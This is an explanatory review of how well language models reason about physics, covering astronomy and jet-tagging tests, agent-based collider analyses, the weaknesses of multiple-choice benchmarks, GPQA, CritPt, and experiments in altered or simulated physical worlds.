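- Counting days from the first detection, rather than giving dates, made it easier for them to find the rise and fall.

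None of these changes adds any physics, so a researcher who had used magnitudes and dates might have underestimated the models' knowledge of supernovae.

Sfaradi tested two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss, with five answers per object. He then calculated the probability that at least one of the five was correct. It was about 0.8 for the larger GPT-oss and 0.5 for the larger Llama, and Qwen did worse. He describes 0.5 as close to random guessing, but that is a mistake. Someone who flips a coin five times gets at least one correct answer with probability

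$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.97 .$$

A score of 0.5 means all five answers were wrong for about half the objects. A model would get this score if it always gave the same label and the two classes were equally common, or if it often gave no usable answer. Even GPT-oss's score of 0.8 is below what coin flips would score, because its answers for the same object tend to agree.

Sfaradi's other measure, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, avoids this problem. A small network trained on such light curves clearly beat both sizes of GPT-oss on that measure. The larger GPT-oss was slightly better than the smaller one but labelled too many objects as supernovae.

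The models' written reasoning is more informative than their scores. Qwen often just repeated the prompt. In one example, Llama listed typical signs of each class, including a slow rise for a tidal disruption event and a rapid rise for a supernova. It found a rise of 14 days in green light, called that slow and chose the wrong class, although many type Ia supernovae take about that long to peak. This looks very much like checklist matching, with no sound basis for deciding how many days count as slow. Llama also got the typical colours wrong.

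GPT-oss went further in the example Sfaradi gives. It used two facts: a type Ia supernova takes 15 to 20 days to reach its peak, and the data began at the first detection rather than at the explosion. An early peak in the data could therefore still fit a supernova. That adjustment requires some idea of what event the times are measured from, which a list of signs doesn't provide.

But in the same reasoning, GPT-oss made a computation error, treating a fading of 0.01 magnitudes a day as perhaps 10% a day when it is about 1%. It also recalled that the light of a tidal disruption event often falls as $t^{-5/3}$, but didn't derive this from the rate at which the star's debris falls back towards the black hole. A few examples can't establish how often GPT-oss reasons this way, and Sfaradi ran it at its lowest reasoning setting.

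### Gemini with fifteen examples

A better-known result on astronomical flares came from a few-shot test rather than a zero-shot one. In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to decide whether a new point of light in the sky was real or a fault in the image. For each telescope, the prompt included 15 solved examples with explanations by astronomers.

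Gemini compared a new image, an older one and the difference between them. Its accuracy was 91.9%, 93.4% and 94.1% on data from three telescopes. Networks trained for this task often exceed 98%, but they need far more labelled images. Cutting the number of examples from 15 to 12 lowered Gemini's accuracy on MeerLICHT telescope data by only half a point, while cutting it to three lowered accuracy by about 6.9 points.

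The prompt also contained a checklist. According to the checklist, for example, a real source is round and about 5 to 10 pixels wide, a streak is probably a cosmic ray, and a source that is half white and half black in the difference image means that the two original images don't line up. The result therefore shows that a general-purpose model can apply a supplied checklist to unfamiliar images, but not whether Gemini could have worked out the checklist from how a telescope forms an image.

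Twelve astronomers rated Gemini's explanations of 200 cases above 4 out of 5 on average. They judged how well each explanation described the images, so a model that followed the checklist carefully would also get a high rating. Stoppa and colleagues say that current language models imitate expert reasoning "without any genuine understanding", but they state this as background and their experiment doesn't test it.

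The study suggests that the missing key to the colours mattered a great deal for jets. Zhang and colleagues gave their models neither criteria nor examples. Adding a few jets with explanations to the prompt might have raised the scores well above 10%, but the test would no longer have been zero-shot, and the models could have scored higher by matching new jets to the examples.

### Writing code instead of labels

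A model can avoid most arithmetic by writing a program to analyse the data. *Agents of Discovery* (Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four OpenAI models on simulated collisions that each produced two jets. The models worked as teams of agents, in which one agent planned the analysis and others wrote and checked the code. The agents saw only the output of their programs, not the raw data.

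The agents had to determine whether the data contained a new particle. One sample held 121,352 ordinary collisions and 772 in which the new particle, with a mass of 3.5 TeV (3,500 GeV), had decayed into two lighter particles that each became a two-pronged jet. A second sample held only ordinary collisions. The agents knew which sample was which, but not which collisions contained the new particle. For each collision they had five numbers, including the combined mass of the two jets and $\tau_2/\tau_1$ for each jet.

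Diefenbacher and colleagues measured success by

$$\text{SIC} = \frac{\epsilon_S}{\sqrt{\epsilon_B}} ,$$

where $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_B$ are the fractions of signal and background that a selection keeps. It is the factor by which the selection makes the signal stand out more clearly. Each model had 16 runs, and the average best value was 1.3 for GPT-4o, 1.8 for o4-mini, 3.4 for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for GPT-5. A few GPT-5 runs reached about 15.

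All 16 GPT-5 runs included a bump hunt, which looks for an excess of collisions at a particular mass. In eight of them, GPT-5 left the combined mass out of its classifier's training data, which no other model did. This matters because a classifier trained on the mass can learn that collisions near 3.5 TeV are more likely to contain the signal. Selecting its highest-scoring collisions would then also favour background collisions near that mass, creating a false bump.

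GPT-5 therefore avoided a mistake that would have made its result unreliable, but it may not have worked out the reason for itself. Papers describing the technique were published before its training data ended, and it took the precaution in only half of its runs, although the same reason applied to all of them.

In one run, GPT-4.1 made a much more basic mistake. Its program's inputs to the classifier included the labels the classifier had to predict, which marked the sample each collision came from. The classifier therefore separated the samples perfectly, and the run reported that nearly 100% of the data were signal, when the true figure was 0.6%. The planning agent noticed that this was very unlikely but misidentified the cause, and the same mistake appeared when it repeated the analysis. The labels gave the classifier a shortcut, as the hospital marker did in the X-ray study, but here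 an agent had introduced it.

Another GPT-4.1 run had the opposite problem. It searched a wider range of masses, where only one in a thousand collisions in the mixed sample contained the new particle. Its classifier was excellent, with an SIC of about 30, but the agent saw that most of the scores were close to 0.5 and decided that there was no new particle. The program's calculations were sound, but the agent failed to work out that most scores should be close to 0.5 when the signal is this rare, because nearly all the collisions in the two samples are of the same kind.

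Code would remove much of the arithmetic from jet tagging too, but it would change what the accuracy score measures. If an agent trained a classifier on labelled jets, the score would mostly measure the classifier's performance. If the agent wrote its own rules without using labelled jets, a physicist could read them and check, for example, whether a rule for top jets also requires a W boson among the prongs. But published taggers include that requirement, so the agent could have copied it rather than derived it.

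## What multiple-choice benchmarks can and cannot show

A prompt that lists the ten JetClass labels turns jet tagging into a multiple-choice test. Many well-known tests of models' scientific knowledge use this format, and researchers have measured how much of a score can come from the format itself.

### How a model can score without the intended reasoning

Suppose a test asks how far apart the two prongs of a W boson are at a transverse momentum of 500 GeV, and the options are 0.08, 0.32, 3.2 and 32 GeV. The question is meant to test the opening-angle rule, which gives $2 \times 80/500 = 0.32$. A model could also get there in other ways:

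- **Elimination.** 32 GeV is an energy, not an angle, and prongs 3.2 apart wouldn't fit in a jet of radius 0.8. That leaves two options, so a guess is right half the time.
- **Cues in the options.** Three of the four options contain the digits 3 and 2, probably because someone made the wrong answers by altering the right one. Anyone who notices this can discard 0.08 without knowing any physics.
- **Memory.** If the question was in the training data, the model only has to remember which option went with it.
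- **Working backwards.** Multiplying each angle by 250 GeV gives the mass of the particle, and only 0.32 gives 80 GeV. This takes the same formula as the direct route, so it saves little here. It saves much more when the derivation is long, because someone who can't solve an equation can often still check four proposed solutions.

Some of these methods involve real physics. Ruling out an answer by its unit is a basic skill, and physicists often check a result by substituting it back. But the score is the same whichever method the model used.

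### The correction for guessing

If a model knows a share $K$ of the answers and guesses the rest among $n$ options, its expected score is

$$S = K + \frac{1-K}{n} .$$

With four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers gets a quarter of the other 40% right by luck and scores 70%. With ten options it would score 64%. Solving for $K$ gives the usual correction for guessing,

$$K = \frac{S - 1/n}{1 - 1/n} .$$

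By this formula, GPT-5's 16.4% on 11 types of jet is equivalent to knowing 8% of the labels and guessing the rest.

The correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. Suppose it knows 60% of the answers and can rule out two of the three wrong options on every other question. It then scores 80% on average, and the formula estimates its knowledge at 73%. Some exams deduct $1/(n-1)$ of a mark for each wrong answer, so a blind guess gains nothing on average, but guessing after ruling out a wrong option still raises the expected score.

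### Options without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options alone reveal. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer without seeing the question, then scored it on questions left out of the training. The last column below corrects for guessing by showing what share of the answers a model would have to know, guessing the rest at random, to get the same score.

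| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Options only (%) | Equivalent knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 | 66 |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and MMLU has four, so chance accuracy is 10% rather than 25%. Yet the options-only score (accuracy without seeing the question) is slightly higher on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and they seem to be recognisable. On an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and options, the options-only score was 61%.

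In the MMMU-Pro test, a more severe version of the missing-image control, the model saw neither the image nor the question. It still got half the answers right, even though the benchmark was meant to remove such shortcuts. A high score on MMMU-Pro is therefore weak evidence that a model can interpret images.

These results show that the cues exist, but not that frontier models use them. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, without training it for the task, it scored just 23%, and a model that can answer the question doesn't need cues. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The cues that the trained classifier found would account for less than half of that score, though a better classifier might find more.

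### Options in a different order

A model may also choose an option because of its position. To control for this, testers can repeat each question with the right answer in every position and give credit only if the model picks it every time. With four options, random guessing earns credit with probability $(1/4)^4$, or about 0.4%, so a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores just over 60% instead of 70%.

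Artificial Analysis's AA-Symmetry test moves or rewords the options, or negates the question, and checks whether the model's decision still holds. A roundup of benchmark results from April 2026 by Doroshenko includes a test of position bias in 27 models, in which even the best model changed its choice with the order 19.8% of the time. The rate on physics questions may be much lower, because order should matter most when the options are about equally good, and a model that has calculated an answer, such as 0.32, is unlikely to choose an option just because it comes first.

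Reordering the answer options removes the benefit of lucky guesses and of favouring certain positions, but it leaves the cues that Chandak and colleagues found, because the right option's wording stays the same.

### GPQA with and without its options

GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Specialists who had or were working towards a PhD wrote them to be hard to answer by searching the web. The hardest 198 form GPQA Diamond. According to the list of tests on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page, experts with PhDs get 65% of these right, while skilled non-experts get 34%, even with web access. Correcting for guessing among four options lowers these scores to 53% and 12%. The non-experts therefore gained little from eliminating options, which makes GPQA a better test than most multiple-choice benchmarks.

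Chandak and colleagues also had models answer GPQA Diamond questions without the options, and used a second model to compare each answer with the reference. They kept only the 126 questions that two human annotators considered specific enough to have a single right answer. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points across the models, and the best scored 60%.

Blind guessing explains only about half of that drop. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without seeing options and guesses the rest should score 70% with four options, but these figures imply that the best models scored above 80%. They must have gained the rest another way, such as by eliminating options or recognising an answer they couldn't produce. Ruling out two options on each remaining question and guessing between the other two would be enough to reach 80%.

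The models wrote longer answers when they had options, which suggests one way this happens. They typically solved the problem first, and if their result wasn't on the list, they tried again or examined each option in turn. They could therefore tell from the list when they had made a mistake. Researchers have no such list, and the FrontierPhysics agents were particularly bad at noticing their own mistakes.

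A similar comparison on difficult mathematics problems shows that the format also changes which questions a model gets right. Chandak and colleagues measured how well several ways of marking Qwen2.5-7B agreed with a reliable check of its free answers. They used Scott's $\pi$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Multiple-choice marking reached only 0.26, and in 85% of the disagreements the model had picked the right option for a problem it couldn't solve without the options. When it had to judge each option separately, it scored about 50%, close to the 52% for free answers, but $\pi$ was only 0.43 because it had often succeeded on different questions.

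The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its main index in September because the leading models' scores were too close to the maximum to tell them apart. Memorised questions may have contributed to these high scores, as they can with any public test. In the next version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or withheld answers.

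Even so, frontier models score far above the 34% that non-experts reached on GPQA, and elimination alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. Their scores are good evidence that they know a lot of science, but weaker evidence that they derive their answers.

### The Large Physics Benchmark

Barman, Caron and their colleagues, whose benchmark builds on de Regt's account of understanding, use multiple choice for only one of three question types.

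| Type | What the model must produce | Main way to score without the intended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | One of four options | Guessing, elimination and cues |
| Analytically unique | One mathematical expression | Recalling a known result |
| Coding challenge | A program that gets a score between 0 and 1 | Submitting a standard program |

Physicists rate each question from 1 to 5 for difficulty, to gauge the understanding it requires, and for surprise, to gauge creativity. An answer is surprising if the field's standard methods wouldn't lead to it. For the coding challenges, experts divide the range of possible scores into six regions and rate them from 0 to 5. Barman and colleagues argue that a model which consistently solves difficult questions of the second type must have recreated at least some of the steps. They make this claim less strongly for multiple choice, where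 an educated guess can succeed.

The argument assumes that questions experts rate as difficult are also difficult for models. But a question can be hard for a physicist because it requires an obscure result that a model may have memorized.

One of the coding challenges is to pick out collisions that produced four top quarks. The top quarks decay into four b quarks and four W bosons, while much more common processes produce only some of these. The model has to write a program from a single prompt, with no chance to revise, that prepares the data, chooses the features, and builds and trains a classifier. The program runs in isolation from the scoring, so it can't look up the answers.

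Guessing doesn't help on this task, but the score mostly measures the finished classifier, as it did for the agents that Diefenbacher and colleagues tested. A physicist could learn more about the model's understanding by checking whether the program's features reflect the four b quarks and four W bosons.

### CritPt

CritPt, one of the benchmarks that the Yale reviewers corrected, does not use multiple choice. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents 71 unpublished problems that more than 50 physicists wrote based on their own research, and compares their difficulty to a warm-up exercise for a new graduate student. The benchmark also includes 190 smaller tasks that are parts of these problems.

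The physicists made the answers hard to guess as well as hard to find. Many physics results are 0, 1/2 or $\pi$ regardless of the system's details, so a model could often guess them correctly. The problems therefore ask for quantities that depend on the details, such as a number to several decimal places, a large integer or a long formula. In the rare cases where a yes-or-no question was essential, they asked several related ones and required every answer to be right. With five such questions, a guesser's chance of passing falls from one in two to one in 32.

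Many CritPt problems change a published result or apply a known method to a new system. A model that copies the published formula will get these wrong, as two models did with the black string in four dimensions. A correct answer on CritPt is therefore better evidence for the mechanism view than a correct choice on GPQA, although the model may still have adapted a method it remembered.

In 2025 the best model, GPT-5, solved 5.7% of the problems, or 12.6% with web search and code execution. Most other models scored close to zero. Artificial Analysis now ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the original problems, where it scored 35.7% without tools.

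That figure badly understates what current models can do, because some of the original questions and reference answers were wrong. Sous reports that GPT-6 Astra scored no higher on the original version than GPT-5.6-Sol, which scored 32%, although with tools it solved nearly all of the unpublished problems that Chandra and colleagues collected. Ansari and colleagues kept 54 CritPt problems after expert correction, and GPT-5.6-Sol solved 51 of them (94.4%) in at least one of four attempts. CritPt's creators have since released a revised version, and Artificial Analysis now uses a private set of 40 of CritPt's hardest problems in its main index.

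### Humanity's First Exam

A model can get a single question right by luck in any format, so some tests require it to be right repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

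The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each succeeded at least once in every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

A small error rate can produce a drop of this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right $0.97^4$, or 89%, of the time. Kelly and colleagues also chose original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so the results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

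The exam contains little physics. Only four of its 136 families test common sense about the physical world, and only two test reasoning about causes and hypotheticals. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which fits the trouble models had with plots of astronomical data.

Models score lower on questions about scientific images. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer each of 161 such questions three times, with tools for inspecting the images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 questions, or 64%. The leading models stood out more for how consistently they answered correctly than for how many questions they could solve at least once.

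Requiring consistent answers across variants of a question removes most of the benefit of luck, but it doesn't reveal checklist matching. A model that applies the same checklist every time will give the same answers every time. The variants reveal this only if they change something the checklist relies on.

### The case for multiple choice

Frederick J. Kelly introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916 as a fast and objective alternative to marking essays, though he later warned that such tests reduce learning to finding shortcuts. Speed and objectivity are still the main arguments for the format. A program can mark thousands of answers almost for free, and no one has to decide whether two differently written formulas are equal. Multiple choice would have prevented most of the grader errors that the Yale reviewers found, although an error in the answer key would have done just as much damage.

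Cost is a weaker reason to use multiple choice than it used to be. When Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models, free answers marked by a second model cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote so much when given options. The second model agreed with human markers about as well as the human markers agreed with each other. Older models weren't good enough at marking, so the method has only recently become practical.

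Open questions also have problems. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions they examined because, without the options, it wasn't clear what kind of answer was expected. A model could also fool the marker by giving a vague answer or several answers, though they didn't test this. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside open ones, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only on the open version.

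### Jet tagging as a ten-option test

Zhang and colleagues' strict prompt was an open question about jets. Like many of those discarded questions, it failed because it didn't make clear what kind of label to give. Listing the ten labels fixed that for three of the four models.

Jet tagging is a very good multiple-choice test in one respect. The options are the same for every jet, so their wording can't reveal which label is right. If the ten classes are equally common, even the best classifier that sees only the options and not the jet would score 10%.

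Elimination is a bigger problem. Suppose a model can tell only whether a jet contains an electron or muon. If it does, the label must be Hqql or Tbl, and a guess is right half the time. If it doesn't, eight labels remain. The expected score is

$$0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 0.2 ,$$

which is already twice the chance level. In general, signs that sort ten equally common classes into $G$ groups give a score of $G/10$, because each group contributes one tenth however many classes it contains.

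If the model can also count the cores, the classes fall into six groups. QCD, H4q, Hqql, Tbqq and Tbl each have a unique combination of the two signs, and the other five classes all have two cores and no electron or muon. A model that read both signs perfectly and guessed among those five would score 60%. The signs are less clear in real jets, so the actual score would be lower, but a model could still score well above chance from these two signs without understanding why a top quark leaves three cores. Correcting for guessing would only lower the 60% to 56%, so it wouldn't reveal that lack of understanding.

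Someone reasoning from the physics would also work through the options one by one, asking what each possible particle would have left in the detector and which fits best, so doing this isn't a shortcut here. But the list makes it easier by providing all the candidates. A physicist looking at real data has to consider that the jet came from something not on the list, whereas a model taking the test has to choose one of the ten labels, even if the jet came from an unknown particle.

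## Whether models can reason under altered physical laws

In familiar physics, a remembered answer usually matches a derived one. An altered-physics test changes a law or a constant so that the two differ. The formulas and signs a model remembers still lead to the standard answer, so it can reliably get the new one only by working out what the change implies. PhysiCo, by contrast, changed the format but kept the physics the same.

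A good test needs a question whose answer differs under the old and new laws. Answering it should also take more than one substitution, because a model given a formula and all the numbers only has to do arithmetic. Some tests state the new law. Others give observations from which the model must infer the law before using it, so a wrong answer can come from either step.

### A race under F = mv

In ordinary mechanics $F = ma$, so a steady push makes an object speed up. If the law were $F = mv$ instead, in suitable units, a steady push would give a steady speed, $v = F/m$, and the object would stop as soon as the push ended.

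Two blocks race over a distance $L$, both under the same push $F$, and one is twice as heavy as the other. Under the altered law, the time for a block of mass $m$ is

$$t = \frac{L}{v} = \frac{mL}{F},$$

so the heavy block takes twice as long. Under the ordinary law, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(F/m)\,t^2$ and therefore

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2mL}{F}},$$

so it takes only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as long. The lighter block wins in both worlds. Someone who relies on everyday experience will name the right winner, and only the ratio shows which law they used.

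A ball thrown off a cliff shows the difference between the laws without any numbers. Once the ball has left the hand, the only force on it is its weight, which points down. Under $F = mv$ its velocity must also point down, so it lands at the foot of the cliff instead of farther out, as it would under $F = ma$.

### Three parallel worlds

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) used this world and two others to test Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models received 10 or 12 observations in everyday language, such as a block that halts the instant someone stops pulling it, but never saw the laws.

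- In the $F = mv$ world, force sets speed instead of acceleration.
- In the Aristotelian world, heavy things fall faster than light ones, flames rise and stones sink of their own accord, a cart stops when no one pushes it, and the Sun and stars follow separate rules.
- In Decay World, every measured property of an isolated system shrinks by 1% per second, with no friction or other cause. The same rate applies to a weight on a spring, a sealed cup of hot water, a spinning top and an orbiting marble.

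Each run had four stages. In the induction stage, the model proposed the smallest set of rules that explained the observations. It then restated the rules so that someone else could use them (formulation), applied them to five new situations (prediction), and looked for mistakes in its earlier answers (review). Every stage took place in a new session. For formulation and prediction, the model had only its answer from the previous stage.

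A run passed if the induction, the formulation and all five predictions were right. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised and not repeat one another. Zhang banned words such as "acceleration" and "energy" from the induction answers, and using one counted as a failure, even to say it didn't apply. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged every answer. They disagreed often enough in each world to trigger a human review of the disputed cases.

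Each model had five runs per world. The last column shows the number of runs in which all five predictions were right, regardless of the results in the other stages.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All runs passed | All predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F = mv$ | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
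| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The pass rate for $F = mv$ understates how well the models did the physics. GPT-5.5 got the induction, formulation and predictions right in every run, and failed three runs only because its rules were badly organised. Zhang says Gemini went back to $F = ma$ in four of its five runs. But in three of those four, all its predictions were right, including that the ball drops straight down. Rules that amounted to $F = ma$ would not have given that answer, so the fault in those runs was probably narrower, such as a missing condition or a banned word.

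These predictions are good evidence that the models can work within an unfamiliar law, but they are not very hard to make. One of the observations describes a stone dropping straight down when a moving hand releases it, which nearly answers the question about the cliff.

The Aristotelian world isn't new to the models, because textbooks describe it and explain why it is wrong. Some failures there were clear mistakes, such as Gemini twice predicting that an arrow would fall straight down on leaving the bow, although the observations include an arrow that flies on for many paces. Others are debatable. Claude lost a run partly for predicting that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber without air, when the accepted answer was that such a chamber can't exist. Aristotle believed this, but it doesn't follow from the 12 observations, so a model gets credit on that question for recognising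 Aristotle and recalling his opinion.

### Right direction, wrong amount

The pattern was clearest in Decay World, where the models made 60 numerical predictions and got the direction of the change right every time but the amount wrong in 23. In the $F = mv$ world, none of their 45 numerical predictions had the wrong direction or used a ratio taken from $F = ma$.

The most common mistake in Decay World was to assume that energy loses 1% per second and to calculate everything else from that. The energy of a spinning wheel goes as the square of its rate of spin, so the rate would then fall by only about 0.5% per second. For a wheel that starts at 200 radians per second, the two methods give, after 100 seconds,

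$$200 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 200 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 121 .$$

The observations rule out the higher figure. In one, a top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds, so the spin itself falls by 1% per second. Using energy here is the same kind of mistake that Ran and colleagues found with their trap problems, where a familiar method no longer applied. The mistake may have begun before the prediction stage, since a model that had written a poor rule earlier could by then no longer check it against the observations.

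Some of the 23 errors may come from the test, because the orbit question is inconsistent. The accepted answer is that an orbital radius of 1 metre shrinks by 1% per second, to 0.55 metres after a minute. But Zhang keeps ordinary gravity, under which a marble speeds up as its orbit shrinks, while the decay rule requires its speed to fall. A physicist who assumed that the marble loses 1% of its speed per second, as a freely moving ball would, would find that the radius shrinks twice as fast, to about 0.30 metres.

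The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. Thirty runs contained an error in the first three stages, and in 22 of them the model's review reported none. The models were at a disadvantage because they reviewed their answers without seeing the observations again. They also had little reason to regard some of the "errors" as wrong, such as the feather's fall. The agents in FrontierPhysics had similar trouble finding their own mistakes.

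Five runs per model are too few to rank the three models, and their makers have since released stronger ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

### DiscoverPhysics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lets models run their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds. In one world, the force between two particles weakens unusually fast with distance. In another, it switches between attraction and repulsion. Others contain invisible sources of gravity or a steady drift in one direction. The researchers published 11 of the worlds and kept the rest private so that future models can't train on them.

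In each round, a model chooses where to put its test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them. The simulator returns their paths with random noise. After at most 16 rounds, the model submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts the motion of new particles. The model passes if the program's mean squared error is below 10% of the natural spread of the paths and Claude Opus 4.6 scores the explanation at least 9 out of 10 on criteria written by experts.

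Wiemann and colleagues tested 11 models, with five attempts at each world.

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt (%) | Worlds passed at least once in five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss (two sizes), Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

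GPT-5.5 scored more than 20 times as high as GPT-5.4 on a single attempt. Because scores can jump that much between successive versions, these results are a poor guide to what models released since then can do. Both leading models ran at their default reasoning settings, and more reasoning might have raised their scores.

The best answers went beyond fitting a curve. In one world, a central particle attracts the others while space itself pushes everything outwards. Claude Opus 4.7 found that the acceleration away from the centre was

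$$a = -\frac{A}{r} + B\,r ,$$

with $A$ about 8 and $B$ about 0.05. It also pointed out that the two effects cancel at $r = \sqrt{A/B}$, which is about 12.6, and that a particle's mass makes no difference.

In the world with the alternating force, whether Claude found the law depended largely on which experiments it chose. The strength of that force varies as $\cos(\pi t/2)$, so it vanishes at $t = 1$ and has fully reversed by $t = 2$. In one run, Claude noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated, measured for longer and found the law. In another, it failed after guessing a constant force from the early motion and then taking measurements at even shorter times. The cosine is close to 1 at those times, so a constant force fits well and the measurements couldn't show that the guess was wrong.

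Worlds with hidden structure were the hardest. In the world with invisible matter, the two leading models completed ten runs in total and never proposed that such matter existed. Knowing about dark matter, one of the best-known ideas in physics, wasn't enough for them to recognise its effects in unfamiliar data. In one run, Claude measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

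Other failures had little to do with physics. Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the 50 runs in which the leading models' predictions missed the threshold in the public worlds. In 16 of them, the model being tested had the right idea but wrote a faulty program. In the world with an ordinary inverse-square attraction, GPT-5.5 found the correct force in four of its five runs, but those programs broke down when a particle passed straight through the centre.

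The researchers conclude that good predictions don't guarantee a good explanation. GPT-5.5 had the smallest prediction errors, while Claude explained slightly more. That conclusion seems right, but one of their examples is doubtful. In a two-dimensional world with a fractional force law, Qwen3.5 predicted the motion almost perfectly with an inverse-square force but scored only 5 out of 10 for its explanation. A fractional law with exponent $\alpha$ gives a force that falls as $1/r^{3-2\alpha}$ in two dimensions, which is exactly inverse-square when $\alpha = 1/2$. The tiny errors suggest that Qwen found the right force and lost points for describing it in simpler terms.

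### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that could predict motion but didn't seem to have learned the force behind it. The main experiment used a network trained only on orbits. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, it had 109 million parameters, about ten thousand times fewer than the largest language models.

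The network learned from 10 million simulated sequences, each listing the positions of a sun and its planets over time. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). Vafa and colleagues then trained it briefly to give the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. A network that already relied on Newton's law,

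$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} ,$$

should have needed few examples, but its forces were poor.

They repeated the exercise on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law each time when they applied it to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search didn't cause the failure.

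Part of the explanation may be how the network received its data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, and that the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. They trained similar networks on ordinary numbers instead and varied how much of the orbit each one received. A network given only the last two positions represented the force almost exactly. One given 100 positions represented the force less well, but represented the shape of the elliptical orbit almost exactly.

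Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a\,(\Delta t)^2 ,$$

where the force gives the acceleration $\vec a$. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler could have done before Newton. The ellipse gave better long-range predictions in Liu and colleagues' tests. Its weakness would appear under altered physics, because most other force laws don't produce ellipses.

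Both experiments show only that a network can predict accurately without learning the force law. They provide little evidence about whether a frontier model understands gravity, because these networks were not trained on physics books.

### The smaller test of language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training them on orbits. All three are far behind today's models. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed a planet's position at 450 points in time and the size of the force on it at ten of those points. The force values were labelled "outcomes", and the prompt didn't mention force. The models had to fill in the missing values, and most of their answers were poor.

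A model could have found the pattern in the published example, where multiplying either of the first two known outcomes by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives 0.0212. But it had to guess what the numbers measured and then write out hundreds of very small values, so it could have failed by misidentifying the numbers or making arithmetic errors, even if it understood the physics. The Algorithmic Bridge overstates the result in writing that the language models predicted the orbits accurately and then made up strange force laws, because this test didn't ask them to predict orbits.

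### Habit or inability

A model may fail a test of altered physics because it habitually corrects odd premises, even if it understands both the real law and the altered one. Most questions that contradict known physics contain a mistake, so correcting the mistake without comment is usually helpful.

Some of Zhang's Aristotelian results fit this explanation. In one run, Claude wrote that it would not "silently import a standard-physics answer" and gave the example of a feather falling like an iron ball. Claude evidently knew which answer to avoid, but mentioning that answer counted against the run.

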